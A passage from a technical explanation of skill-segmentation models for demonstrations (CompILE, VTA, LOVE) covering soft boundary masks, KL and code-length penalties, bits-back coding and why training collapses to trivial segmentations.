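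The mask uses a product over all earlier boundaries because the encoder can place soft boundaries in the wrong order. Suppose the example had a third segment and the encoder put the second boundary at step 2, before the first. Then $c_2$ is 0, 1, 1, 1, so the mask of segment 2 is zero everywhere and segment 3 gets the weights 0, 0, 0.8, 1. A misplaced boundary produces an empty segment, but the other segments still cover the recording.

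Once training is over, the encoder can take the most likely step as the boundary and cut the recording there.

### How the masks enter the computation

The masks allow the encoder to hide earlier segments without deleting them. On pass $i$, CompILE multiplies the LSTM's hidden state at each step by

$$\text{mask}_i(t) = \prod_{j=0}^{i-1} c_j(t),$$

the probability that all earlier segments are over. On the second pass through the four-step example, these factors are 0, 0, 0.8 and 1. The hidden state is zero after steps 1 and 2, so the LSTM arrives at step 3 with an empty memory. The factor $1 - c_i(t)$ is missing here because the network has not yet found the end of the current segment and must be able to look for it.

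Choosing the code needs a similar adjustment, since a soft segment has no definite last step. CompILE averages the code scores $h^t$ over the possible last steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(b_i = t+1)\, h^t.$$

The shift by one is needed because $b_i$ marks the first step of the following segment. In the example, the code for segment 1 comes from a weighted average of the scores at step 2 (weight 0.8) and step 3 (weight 0.2). A Gumbel-softmax then turns the averaged scores into a soft choice of code. Kipf and colleagues also tried a learned attention mechanism that could take the code from anywhere in the segment, but the results were similar and the attention usually focused on the last step.

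Finally, the masks weight the reconstruction. Segment $i$ contributes

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t P(t \in C_i)\, \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z_i)\Big],$$

and in practice CompILE estimates this expectation from a single sample. This is where the boundaries get their gradient. Suppose the policy for segment 1's code gives the action at step 3 a probability of 0.1, and the policy for segment 2's code gives it 0.9. The distortion at that step is

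$$-(0.2 \ln 0.1 + 0.8 \ln 0.9) \approx 0.54 \text{ nats}.$$

If the encoder put all the boundary probability on step 3, the distortion would be 0.11 nats. Each 0.01 of probability that the encoder moves from step 4 to step 3 reduces the distortion by about 0.022 nats, so gradient ascent moves the boundary toward step 3. A hard cut would not provide this gradient.

Soft samples seem to matter most while the model is still learning boundaries and codes together. In a task where a simulated arm touches targets in order, fixing the Gumbel-softmax temperature at 0.1 instead of 1 lowered the share of exactly placed boundaries from 62 to 41 percent. When Kipf and colleagues supplied either the true boundaries or the true codes during training, low temperatures did no harm.

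Because the boundaries are soft, each of the $M$ segments requires a pass over all $T$ steps, so the computation grows as $O(TM)$. That is 39 LSTM steps for the walk and 126 for the longest training demonstrations, which Kipf and colleagues cut off at 42 steps. Gopalakrishnan, Irie and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Temporal Abstractions with Slot-based Transformers*, criticised the repeated passes as slow and pointed out that a sequential model can't revise an early boundary based on later steps. Their own model, SloTTAr, processes the whole recording in parallel, with a transformer that assigns steps to "slots", one per segment. They report training up to seven times faster on existing benchmarks. SloTTAr also builds masks from cumulative sums, but it multiplies by the cumulative sum of only the preceding slot. Its masks need not add up to 1 while the boundaries are still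 soft.

### Policies and the decision to stop

CompILE trains a separate policy for each code. The policies share the convolutional layers that process the map and differ in the layers that turn the result into action probabilities. In early experiments this generalised better than one policy with the code as an extra input. While the code is still soft, the model mixes the policies in proportion to the weights:

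$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s, z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q(z = k)\, \pi_k(a \mid s).$$

The policies have no memory, so each action depends only on the current state and the code. A policy can walk to the heart, but it can't take three steps north and then stop unless the map shows its progress. Kipf and colleagues left recurrent policies to later work, though tasks where the agent observes only part of the state would require them.

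An agent can't use the encoder while it acts, because the softmax over time requires a score for every step of the recording. CompILE therefore also trains a termination policy. This policy has the same architecture as the boundary network but separate parameters, and it replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each step's score into a probability independently of the other steps. Its training target is 1 at the encoder's most likely boundary and 0 elsewhere, so on the first pass over the walk, the target is 1 at step 5. The agent ends the current skill once the termination probability exceeds 0.5.

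In DDO, termination probabilities are part of the likelihood and help determine where the boundaries fall. CompILE's termination policy only copies boundaries the encoder has already chosen. Its targets are fixed positions with no gradient, so training does not penalise a boundary that is impossible to recognise as it happens. The agent may therefore not stop at the right moment, even if CompILE segments the recordings well.

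*Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* did without this component when it compared CompILE with other methods on Atari games. It first treated the Poisson distribution as the stopping rule, but stopping every skill after 15 steps worked better, so it used that fixed limit. CompILE had been trained with seven segments on 300-step demonstrations, so the average segment was about 43 steps long, if none was empty. Agents using CompILE's skills averaged 439 points on Space Invaders, less than agents using DDO's options or the paper's own. This is weak evidence against CompILE's segments, because the skills ran for only about a third of their average length in training.

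### The training objective

CompILE maximises the reconstruction term minus a weighted KL term. Written out with the approximation that Kipf and colleagues describe in their appendix, the objective is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}_i \;-\; \beta \left[\, \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_i \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big) \;+\; M \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(q(b_1 \mid x) \,\|\, p(b_1)\big) \right].$$

CompILE uses a single weight $\beta$ on the KL terms for both the codes and the boundaries. It computes these terms with the ordinary categorical distributions rather than their relaxed versions.

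The second term in the bracket includes only the first boundary. The prior for a later boundary depends on where the previous one was, and during training that position is spread over several steps. Kipf and colleagues assume that segments are independent, that behaviour in all of them comes from the same distribution, and that the encoder is shared. Under these assumptions, they account for the other boundaries by multiplying the first boundary's KL term by $M$.

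This approximation can be quite inaccurate for an individual demonstration. In the walk, the segment lengths are 4, 6 and 3, so if the encoder is certain about the first boundary, the boundary penalty is three times 1.78, or 5.4 nats. The penalty would be 9.0 nats if the six-step errand came first and 4.5 if the three-step errand did. Scoring all three lengths separately would give about 6 nats in any of these orders. Over a large dataset, these differences average out if first segments are like the others. They would not average out if every demonstration began with a long reach across a table, and the penalty would then discourage that first segment in particular. For such cases, Kipf and colleagues mention an alternative, a prior on each segment's soft length, which is the sum of its mask. In the four-step example, the soft lengths are 2.2 and 1.8.

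The four-step example also shows what $\beta$ does to a boundary. Hold the codes and policies fixed and allow only steps 3 and 4 as positions. The Poisson prior with rate 3 is indifferent between them, since it gives lengths 2 and 3 the same probability. The action at step 3 is nine times as likely if the boundary has already passed, so Bayes' rule, taking the end of the recording as given, puts the boundary at step 3 with probability 0.90. The encoder that maximises CompILE's objective has odds of

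$$\frac{q(b_1 = 3)}{q(b_1 = 4)} = 9^{\,1/(M\beta)}, \qquad M = 2.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this gives a probability of 0.75, which is less certain than the result from Bayes' rule because the objective counts a single free boundary twice. The probability rises to 0.90 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.99998 at $\beta = 0.1$. The smaller $\beta$ is, the less evidence the encoder needs to place a boundary with high confidence.

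Kipf and colleagues have a public code repository, but their paper does not give the value of $\beta$ used in any experiment. The appendix gives only a range, from 0 to 1. Within that range, $\beta$ can weaken the KL penalty but not raise it above its ordinary weight of 1. With a weight below 1, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log-likelihood, because it subtracts only part of the KL divergence.

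### What the user has to set

The user fixes $M$, the number of segments, before training. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* stresses that CompILE treats $M$ as a setting of the encoder rather than inferring it. Kipf and colleagues rejected the obvious neutral choice, $M = T$, which would allow a boundary at every step. Their reason was that the structure of the computation would then vary with the length of each demonstration, making batch training awkward. Setting $M = T$ would also raise the computational complexity from $O(TM)$ to $O(T^2)$.

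In their main experiments, Kipf and colleagues gave the model the true number of errands, which they describe as a form of weak supervision. This helps considerably. With three segments and ten codes, the codes can carry at most $3 \ln 10 \approx 6.9$ nats about a demonstration, whatever the value of $\beta$. The model also can't split a thirteen-step walk into thirteen segments. It could still put everything into one segment and leave the other two empty, but the Poisson prior penalises this heavily. With only one segment ($M = 1$), CompILE becomes an ordinary variational autoencoder with one code per demonstration, which Kipf and colleagues used as a baseline. The boundaries become less accurate when $M$ is wrong.

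SloTTAr relaxes this requirement but doesn't remove it. It learns how many slots to use for each demonstration, with a KL penalty toward a histogram of the true subtask counts in the training data. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that this is also weak supervision.

Kipf and colleagues report that the exact Poisson rate made little difference, though they give no figures for other rates. This is a little surprising, because demonstrations in the arm-control task ran for up to 100 steps with three to five targets. Under a rate of 3, a 20-step segment would incur a penalty of 23 nats before the multiplication by $M$. Without the value of $\beta$, we can't tell whether the gain in reconstruction outweighed such penalties or $\beta$ was small enough to make the prior nearly irrelevant.

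Other users have chosen very different settings. *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans* (2022) used CompILE to extract skills from expert demonstrations of a parking task and a writing task:

| | Codes $K$ | Segments $M$ | Expected segment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kipf and colleagues, grid world | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans*, parking | 16 | 4 | 10 |
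| *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans*, writing | 24 | 8 | 250 |

The researchers had to set the number of codes high because many codes ended up with no segments. The number of codes a user asks for is thus an upper limit on the number of skills, and the model may use far fewer. For parking, the researchers also penalized errors in the change from one state to the next.

### Gaussian codes

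Kipf and colleagues also trained a version in which each code is a vector of 32 real numbers. It handles boundaries the same way, with the same masks and Poisson prior. The prior on codes becomes a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_d$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_d$ for each dimension and draws the code as $z_d = \mu_d + \sigma_d\,\epsilon_d$, where $\epsilon_d$ is standard Gaussian noise. This sampling step is differentiable, so the codes no longer need the Gumbel-softmax. Infinitely many codes can't each have a separate policy, so a single policy takes as input the processed state and the code, which first passes through a linear layer.

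The code part of the penalty for one segment is now

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{d=1}^{32} \big( \mu_d^2 + \sigma_d^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_d^2 \big).$$

This changes the role of $\beta$, because only the weighted KL term limits the information in Gaussian codes, while $M$ and $K$ limit it in discrete codes whatever the penalty. A choice among ten codes conveys at most 2.30 nats, even if $\beta$ is zero. One Gaussian dimension with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 already has a KL divergence of 3.8 nats, and 32 such dimensions would have 122. The architecture allows the encoder to describe a whole demonstration in one Gaussian code, down to the individual turns, if the policy can decode it.

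## What does an information penalty on skill codes charge for?

CompILE, VTA and the metacontroller all penalise the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and a prior. This divergence includes both the information that a code carries about the demonstration and the mismatch between how often the codes are used overall and the prior. LOVE adds a different penalty, which leaves out the mismatch and applies only where a segment begins.

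### Information plus mismatch

Let $x$ be the stretch of recording that one code describes, and let $\bar q(z)$ be the average of $q(z \mid x)$ over the whole dataset, which is how often the encoder uses each code. The mutual information between recording and code is

$$I(x; z) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)} \left[ \ln \frac{q(z \mid x)}{\bar q(z)} \right].$$

It measures how much the code reveals about the recording, and it is zero if the encoder has the same distribution over codes for every recording. To relate it to the penalty, multiply and divide by $\bar q(z)$ inside the logarithm of the KL divergence:

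$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{q(z \mid x)}{\bar q(z)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\bar q(z)}{p(z)}\right] = I(x; z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar q(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The last term is the mismatch between average code use and the prior. It is never negative, so the average KL divergence is an upper bound on the mutual information.

*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) used this bound to train neural networks with an information bottleneck. Tishby and colleagues proposed the bottleneck in 1999 as a way to find an encoding that predicts a target well while retaining little about the input. The mutual information is hard to compute because $\bar q(z)$ is an average over all the data. Replacing $\bar q(z)$ with a simple distribution gives a quantity that gradient descent can minimise, but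 that quantity also includes the mismatch between the two distributions.

CompILE has ten codes and a uniform prior, so we can calculate both parts for a few simple encoders:

| What the encoder does for each segment | Information | Mismatch | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the uniform prior | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always names the same code | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Names one of two codes, each equally often | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
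| Names one of ten codes, each equally often | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Splits its weight between two codes, with all ten equally common overall | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

With a uniform prior over ten codes, CompILE's penalty for one segment is $\ln 10$ minus the entropy of the encoder's distribution. It can't exceed 2.30 nats, and it falls only when the encoder is less certain which code to assign. An encoder that always assigns the same code therefore incurs the same penalty as one that uses all ten and is certain of each choice, even though the single code carries no information about the demonstration. This means the penalty gives no incentive to describe behaviour with a small set of reusable skills.

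The mismatch can also be serious with Gaussian codes. Alemi and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a 256-dimensional Gaussian code. Its error rose sharply when they set the bottleneck strength above about 0.01, where the code carried less than the 3.3 bits (2.30 nats) needed to name one of ten digits. But the best results came with a KL divergence of 10 to 100 bits. They describe this as the mutual information, although it is only an upper bound on it. The surplus could be detail about the handwriting or mismatch with the Gaussian prior, and we can't tell which from the KL divergence alone.

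The user fixes $M$, so CompILE's penalty on the codes has the same number of terms however the encoder cuts the recording. A larger $\beta$ increases the penalty on informative codes but adds none for an extra segment. If the encoder leaves a segment empty and returns the prior for its code, the penalty for that code is zero, but it would also be zero for a full segment with an equally uninformative code. A heavier penalty therefore leads to less informative codes and does not directly reduce the number of segments.

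The penalty also applies to information that the skill policy could get from the state. Suppose that every agent starting beside a heart fetched it first. The state would then reveal the subtask, but encoding it would still add 2.30 nats to the penalty, because CompILE's prior doesn't depend on the state. The model therefore scores best when the code omits such information, even if an annotator would consider it the name of the subtask.

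### The KL divergence as a message length

The KL divergence also has an exact interpretation in terms of compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a trained model and the states of a demonstration, and the sender wants to transmit the actions. The obvious method is to choose a code $z$ and send it, which takes $-\ln p(z)$ nats, then send whatever information about the actions the skill policy leaves uncertain, which takes another $-\ln p(a \mid s, z)$ nats.

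*Lossless compression with state space models using bits back coding* (2021) explains why this wastes space. Once the receiver has the actions, it can run the sender's own procedure to work out $z$, so the sender has in effect transmitted the code twice. Bits-back coding, an idea that the paper credits to Wallace (1990) and Hinton and van Camp (1993), recovers the waste as follows:

1. The sender takes some bits from another message that it also has to deliver, and uses them in place of random numbers to draw $z$ from the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x)$.
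2. It sends the name of $z$ and then the actions.
3. The receiver decodes the actions, computes the same distribution $q(z \mid x)$, and works out which bits must have led to that choice of $z$.

The receiver gets those bits of the other message for free. On average they amount to the entropy of $q(z \mid x)$, so the net cost is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\ln p(a \mid s, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\ln p(z)\big] - H\big(q(z \mid x)\big) = \text{distortion} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

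This is the negative ELBO. When CompILE's encoder splits its weight evenly between two codes, naming one takes 2.30 nats, and 0.69 are recovered from the choice between them, leaving a net 1.61, as in the table. When the encoder is certain of one code, nothing is recovered. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) concludes that any method that maximises the ELBO implicitly minimises the length of a bits-back message.

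Training on the ELBO is thus already a form of compression. Jiang and colleagues wanted to add another compression penalty because the ELBO measures only the total length of the message. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) separates the negative ELBO into distortion $D$ and rate $R$ and shows that very different models can have the same sum. If $H$ is the entropy of the data, a sufficiently flexible model can put all the information into the code ($R = H$, $D = 0$) or ignore the code and model the data with the decoder alone ($R = 0$, $D = H$). Both have a total of $H$, as do all the mixtures in between.

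Alemi and colleagues demonstrated this with synthetic data. A hidden variable took one of two values, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the observations carried 0.5 nats of information about it. A flexible model trained on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but its code had a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to minimise distortion at a target rate of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999 nats and its codes formed two clusters that closely matched the hidden values. Dozens of random initialisations gave essentially the same results. However, they had to supply the correct rate, and for a set of demonstrations nobody knows how much information the natural skill codes should carry.

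### What VTA charges for

VTA has three kinds of latent variable, so it has more ways to divide up the same total. Kim and colleagues designed it for sequences of images without actions. Each frame $o_t$ comes with a boundary variable $m_t$, a code $z_t$ and a state abstraction $y_t$, which is a short vector describing that frame. (Kim and colleagues write the state abstraction as $s_t$, the symbol used above for the state of the environment.) The model assigns them the joint probability

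$$p(o, y, z, m) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(o_t \mid y_t)\; p(m_t \mid y_t)\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, z_t, m_{t-1})\; p(z_t \mid z_{<t}, m_{t-1}).$$

The boundary variable $m_t$ is 1 on the last frame of a segment and 0 elsewhere. If $m_{t-1} = 0$, the model copies the old code, so $z_t = z_{t-1}$. If $m_{t-1} = 1$, it draws a new code from a distribution that depends on all the earlier codes. The state abstraction changes with every frame, but at a boundary the model discards its memory of previous frames and restarts from the new code. The code affects the images only through the state abstraction.

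The encoder first infers all the boundaries, using a network that takes in neighbouring frames on both sides. It then infers the codes and finally the state abstractions. Unlike CompILE's soft masks, the sampled boundaries are definite zeros and ones, and only the gradient comes from the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. The KL part of the ELBO has three terms per frame:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \mathrm{KL}_t(\text{boundary}) + \mathrm{KL}_t(\text{code}) + \mathrm{KL}_t(\text{state abstraction}) \Big].$$

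Within a segment, the encoder and the prior both copy the previous code with certainty, so their distributions over the code are identical and its KL divergence is zero. In a sequence of 18 frames with two segments, VTA's penalty therefore counts the code twice, once per segment, and counts the boundary variable and the state abstraction 18 times each.

Each new code adds to the information penalty, which should favour long segments, but two features of the model weaken that incentive. First, the state abstraction can carry the same information as the code, and moving a nat from one to the other leaves the total penalty unchanged. Second, the prior over codes is a trained network conditioned on earlier codes, so even picking a new code for every frame adds almost nothing to the penalty if the next code is easy to predict.

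One of Kim and colleagues' comparisons fits this explanation. They trained VTA and a similar model without segments on the same million frames from an agent moving at random through a 3D maze, and the two reached similar ELBOs. Kim and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that VTA finds a hierarchy without losing accuracy, but it also means that the objective gave the segmented model no clear advantage.

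Much of VTA's success at segmentation seems to have come from its preset limits on segments. Its prior probability of a boundary drops to 0 once a sequence has reached the maximum number of segments, and rises to 1 once a segment has reached the maximum length. One dataset showed bouncing balls that change colour when they hit a wall, in 20-frame sequences limited to five segments of at most ten frames each. VTA placed boundaries at bounces and colour changes. Without the limits, it failed to find sensible segments and reduced to the model without segments.

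With the limits, VTA treated each hallway in the maze as a segment, so an agent could plan by predicting one code per hallway instead of every frame. Given the same computing budget, this agent did better at reaching goals than one that planned frame by frame. However, Kim and colleagues judged the segment boundaries only by eye.

### LOVE's code length

When Jiang and colleagues adapted VTA, they removed the preset limits and added a penalty on the code length, which is the expected number of nats needed to send a demonstration's sequence of skill codes.

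LOVE starts from the observation that a receiver doesn't need a code at every time step. The receiver can put the agent in the same starting state and run the skill policy for the first code until the stopping rule ends the segment. Only then does it need the next code. The boundaries don't need to be sent, because LOVE's stopping rule depends only on past and current states, which the receiver can also observe. In LOVE, unlike in CompILE, the same network places the boundaries during training and stops the skills when an agent uses them.

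From here on, let $m_t = 1$ mark the first step of a segment, as Jiang and colleagues do. If sender and receiver agree on a prior $p(z)$, the expected cost of a demonstration is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \ln p(z_t) \right].$$

The factor $m_t$ removes every step that doesn't start a segment. Now define the average number of segments and the share of segments that use each code:

$$n_s = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t m_t \right], \qquad p^\star(z) = \frac{1}{n_s}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t m_t\, \mathbb{1}[z_t = z] \right].$$

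Grouping the terms of the expected cost by code gives

$$-\,n_s \sum_z p^\star(z) \ln p(z) = n_s \Big[ H(p^\star) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p^\star \,\|\, p\big) \Big].$$

The KL divergence here is the mismatch from the beginning of this section, now measured over segments. It vanishes if the prior equals the actual code use $p^\star$, so this is the best prior for sending the codes. The code length under that prior is

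$$L_{\text{code}} = n_s\, H(p^\star),$$

the number of segments times the entropy of the codes. LOVE minimises it subject to a limit on the negative ELBO. Without such a limit, the model could get a code length of zero by using one code for everything and reproducing the actions badly. During training, LOVE adds $\lambda L_{\text{code}}$ to the negative ELBO, where $\lambda$ is the bottleneck strength.

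This penalty falls when the model uses fewer segments or fewer codes. If ten codes are equally common, removing one segment lowers the penalty by 2.30 nats. Using five equally common codes instead of ten lowers it by 0.69 nats for each remaining segment. Jiang and colleagues find that LOVE leaves some codes almost unused, and they discard any code whose share is 0.001 or less before giving the skills to an agent.

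But because the code length is a product, it is zero whenever the entropy is zero, however many segments there are. If the state alone determined every action in a task, a model could use one code throughout and start a new segment at every step with no penalty. The code length discourages short segments only when the task requires more than one code.

Jiang and colleagues contrast their penalty with the one in *Minimum Description Length Skills for Accelerated Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper from the previous year (2021). That paper also looks for a set of skills that compresses a large dataset, and it reports good results in a maze. According to Jiang and colleagues, however, it compresses the latent variables at every time step, which in general doesn't give the shortest description. If the prior doesn't depend on the previous code, encoding "yellow" at three steps in a row takes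 three times as many bits as encoding it once. Grouping those steps into one segment therefore doesn't shorten the description.

LOVE's own ELBO, as Jiang and colleagues write it, has the same problem because it includes a KL divergence from a uniform prior at every time step. In the grid world, where LOVE recovered most of the pick-up boundaries, they set the weight of the KL terms to zero. The code length regularised the codes enough on its own, and adding the KL terms often prevented the model from reconstructing the actions.

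### Is the code length a prior?

If LOVE's penalty were the KL divergence from some prior, the sum of distortion and penalty would be an ordinary ELBO. Jiang and colleagues discuss in an appendix whether such a prior exists and leave the question open. The main complication they mention is that the code length doesn't include the probability of the boundaries. They suggest that a hierarchical prior might fix this, but also point out that minimum description length allows codes that don't correspond to any Bayesian prior.

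The treatment of uncertainty is another difference. A KL divergence subtracts the entropy of the encoder's distribution, which is the refund in bits-back coding. LOVE gives no refund. For a single segment, its charge is

$$H(p^\star) = I(x; z) + \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(q(z \mid x)\big),$$

the mutual information plus whatever uncertainty the encoder has left. If the encoder is always certain, the second term is zero and the penalty measures only information.

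The penalties differ most for codes that carry no information. When an encoder draws one of ten codes at random, CompILE's KL divergence is zero and LOVE's code length is 2.30 nats per segment. When the encoder always picks the same code, the values are reversed. LOVE therefore encourages definite choices from a small set of codes, which is closer to what most people mean by a set of skills.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that efficient coding doesn't guarantee a good representation. If a variational autoencoder's latent variable had as many dimensions as the data, bits-back coding would still be asymptotically optimal, but nothing would make the model learn anything useful. In their view, useful structure emerges only with a suitable prior, and LOVE in a sense optimises the prior directly.

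### Three segmentations of coloured frames

To test the penalty without the complications of control, Jiang and colleagues built a dataset called Simple Colors. It has three patterns: three yellow frames, three blue frames and three green frames. A program draws patterns independently with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and joins them into sequences of six patterns, or 18 frames. The entropy of one draw is

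$$-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.055 \text{ nats}.$$

One code per pattern therefore gives a code length of $6 \times 1.055 = 6.33$ nats. Jiang and colleagues report this as 6.32 and call it optimal. The other rows below are arithmetic from their formula, not results that they report:

| Segmentation | Segments | Codes needed | Entropy per code | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
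| One code per frame | 18 | 3 | 1.055 | 18.99 |
| One code per pattern | 6 | 3 | 1.055 | 6.33 |
| One code per pair of patterns | 3 | 9 | 2.110 | 6.33 |
| One code per sequence | 1 | 729 | 6.33 | 6.33 |

The code length rules out a new code for every frame because $p^\star$ ignores the order of the codes. A prior conditioned on the previous codes, like VTA's, could learn that each colour lasts for three frames. The second and third codes in each pattern would then add nothing to the code length, and one code per frame would also have a code length of 6.33 nats.

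But the code length is the same for the other three segmentations. The patterns are independent, so a pair has exactly twice the entropy of one pattern, and merging patterns into pairs halves the number of segments without changing the total. Using one code for the whole sequence also gives the same code length, even though it requires a set of 729 codes ($3^6$) and a decoder that has memorised every sequence.

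As in the grid world, message length alone does not rule out codes for whole sequences. LOVE's limit of ten codes rules them out here, but it still leaves room for nine codes for pairs. Even a small fixed penalty for each stored code would favor three codes over nine, and nine over 729, but LOVE has no such penalty.

The calculation also changes if boundaries can carry information that the code length doesn't count. Suppose a model starts a new segment only when the colour changes, so two yellow patterns in a row become one six-frame segment. The average number of segments falls to 4.2 and the entropy per code is 1.08 nats, so the code length is 4.52 nats. This is below the supposed optimum because the timing of the boundaries shows how often each pattern repeats. In these experiments the ELBO still penalised the boundaries, which offset some of the saving in code length.

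### VTA and LOVE on the Colors data

A second dataset, Conditional Colors, adds some dependence on the past. A program draws the three patterns with equal probability, but recolours a yellow pattern purple if the pattern before it was blue or yellow. Three codes are still enough if the decoder uses the history to choose between yellow and purple. The code length is then $6 \ln 3 \approx 6.59$ nats. Giving purple its own code would raise it to just under 8 nats.

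Jiang and colleagues trained VTA and LOVE five times on each dataset. They used ten codes, a KL weight of 1 and a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.1. Unlike in the grid world, they set no minimum segment length, to isolate the effect of the code length.

| | Simple Colors: VTA | Simple Colors: LOVE | Conditional Colors: VTA | Conditional Colors: LOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative ELBO | 2868 ± 43 | 2838 ± 19 | 2832 ± 7.7 | 2827 ± 1.9 |
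| Boundary precision | 0.87 ± 0.19 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.84 ± 0.22 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Boundary recall | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.16 | 0.83 ± 0.06 |
| Boundary F1 | 0.82 ± 0.13 | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.83 ± 0.19 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Code length (nats) | 7.58 ± 1.3 | 6.34 ± 0.75 | 9.17 ± 1.76 | 6.83 ± 0.51 |

VTA and LOVE have very similar ELBOs, which supports the claim that likelihood alone doesn't determine the segmentation. Most of the negative ELBO comes from reconstructing pixels, and on Simple Colors it varied by about 43 nats between runs of VTA. The two methods' code lengths differed by only 1.2 nats, which is far too small to stand out in the total.

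LOVE's consistency is more convincing than its higher average F1. With five runs each, the F1 differences of 0.09 and 0.07 are smaller than the variation between VTA's runs, so some of those runs must have found good boundaries without a code-length penalty. LOVE's precision was close to 0.99 in every run, meaning nearly all the boundaries it placed were correct. Adjusting $\lambda$ during training raised its F1 to 0.99 on Conditional Colors. Jiang and colleagues don't say outright whether the VTA baseline kept its preset limits on segments, which matters because Kim and colleagues found that VTA needed them.

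On Simple Colors, LOVE reached a nearly optimal code length of 6.34 nats but missed about 15 percent of the true boundaries, so some of its segments covered more than one pattern. The precision and recall imply about 5.2 segments per sequence, not six. The entropy per code must then have been about 1.2 nats, compared with 1.055 for one code per pattern. This is a rough estimate from averages over five runs, but it suggests that LOVE reached this code length with a segmentation somewhat different from the true one. Jiang and colleagues also saw a few runs with a code length below the optimum, where the model shortened its code by reconstructing the frames imperfectly.

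## Why do these models collapse to trivial segmentations?

On the coloured frames, even VTA's poor runs found some of the patterns. When demonstrations include actions, training can fail completely in any of three ways while the model still reproduces the actions well.

In one-step collapse, the model starts a new segment at every time step, and the code just records the action. LOVE's version of the grid world has five actions (four moves and a pick-up), so five of the model's ten codes are enough to represent them. The skill policy can then get the action from the code without using the map.

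In whole-trajectory collapse, one segment covers the demonstration and its code stores the whole sequence. A Gaussian code with 32 dimensions can distinguish a thousand shopping lists, which ten discrete codes can't do. Kipf and colleagues' one-segment baseline worked this way. After training on demonstrations with three errands, it failed completely to reproduce demonstrations with five, while CompILE's reconstructions got only slightly worse. Metacontrollers can fail in a similar way, switching just once per demonstration, if researchers train them together with the sequence model they steer.

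The third failure is an ignored code, where the skill policy predicts the actions without it. This can happen wherever the boundaries fall. The most that a code can reduce the distortion at one step is

$$I(a_t; z \mid s_t) = H(a_t \mid s_t) - H(a_t \mid s_t, z) \;\le\; H(a_t \mid s_t).$$

If the state already determines the action, the right-hand side is zero, and an informative code only adds to the KL penalty.

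A policy with memory can cause the same problem. In the walk where the first target is either the heart or the key, a memoryless policy may remain uncertain for several steps. A policy with memory is uncertain only at the first step, because the direction of that step reveals the target. A code that identifies the target can therefore raise its log-likelihood by 0.69 nats, but any code that separates the two targets carries at least 0.69 nats, so using one doesn't improve the ELBO. Kipf and colleagues warned that their model might not use its codes if its policies had memory.

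Replacing a code with a random one is one way to tell these failures apart. If the model doesn't use the code, its actions stay the same. In one-step collapse, one action changes, and in whole-trajectory collapse, all of them can.

### Evidence of ignored codes in robot data

*Learning Parameterized Skills from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a single state reveals about the task in LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles household objects. A classifier trained to name the task from one observation, without the task description, was right 84 percent of the time on held-out demonstrations, compared with about 1 percent for guessing among the 90 tasks. A skill policy that receives the camera images can therefore usually infer the task by itself. As expected, a plain model with skill codes predicted the actions no better than a single network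 without them.

The problem also appears in newer work on a different family of models. *H2RBench* (2026) tested XSkill, which scores each moment of a recording against a set of skill prototypes. On simple tasks such as pick-and-place, its encoder often gave every prototype the same score. On harder tasks the encoder converged, but the robot performed much worse than with an ordinary policy that had no skill codes. *H2RBench* attributes this mainly to a lack of variety, since the objects were picked up in the same order in every demonstration. A fixed order makes the next subtask predictable, so a skill code has less information to add.

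### Why likelihood does not rule out trivial segmentations

One-step collapse, whole-trajectory collapse and a useful segmentation can all reach zero distortion, which is why Jiang and colleagues object to maximum likelihood. Only the prior's penalty on codes and boundaries could distinguish them, and that penalty can disappear.

Suppose a segment ends with probability $\psi$, and the model then picks the same code again with probability $r$. The probability of having the same code at the next step is

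$$(1-\psi) + \psi r = 1 - \psi(1-r).$$

If $r = 1$, this equals 1 for every value of $\psi$, so a model that ends its segment at every step and always picks the same code again has the same likelihood as one that never ends a segment. In DDO, $r$ can approach 1 only where the state reveals the right option, but VTA's trained prior can learn to repeat a code anywhere within a subtask.

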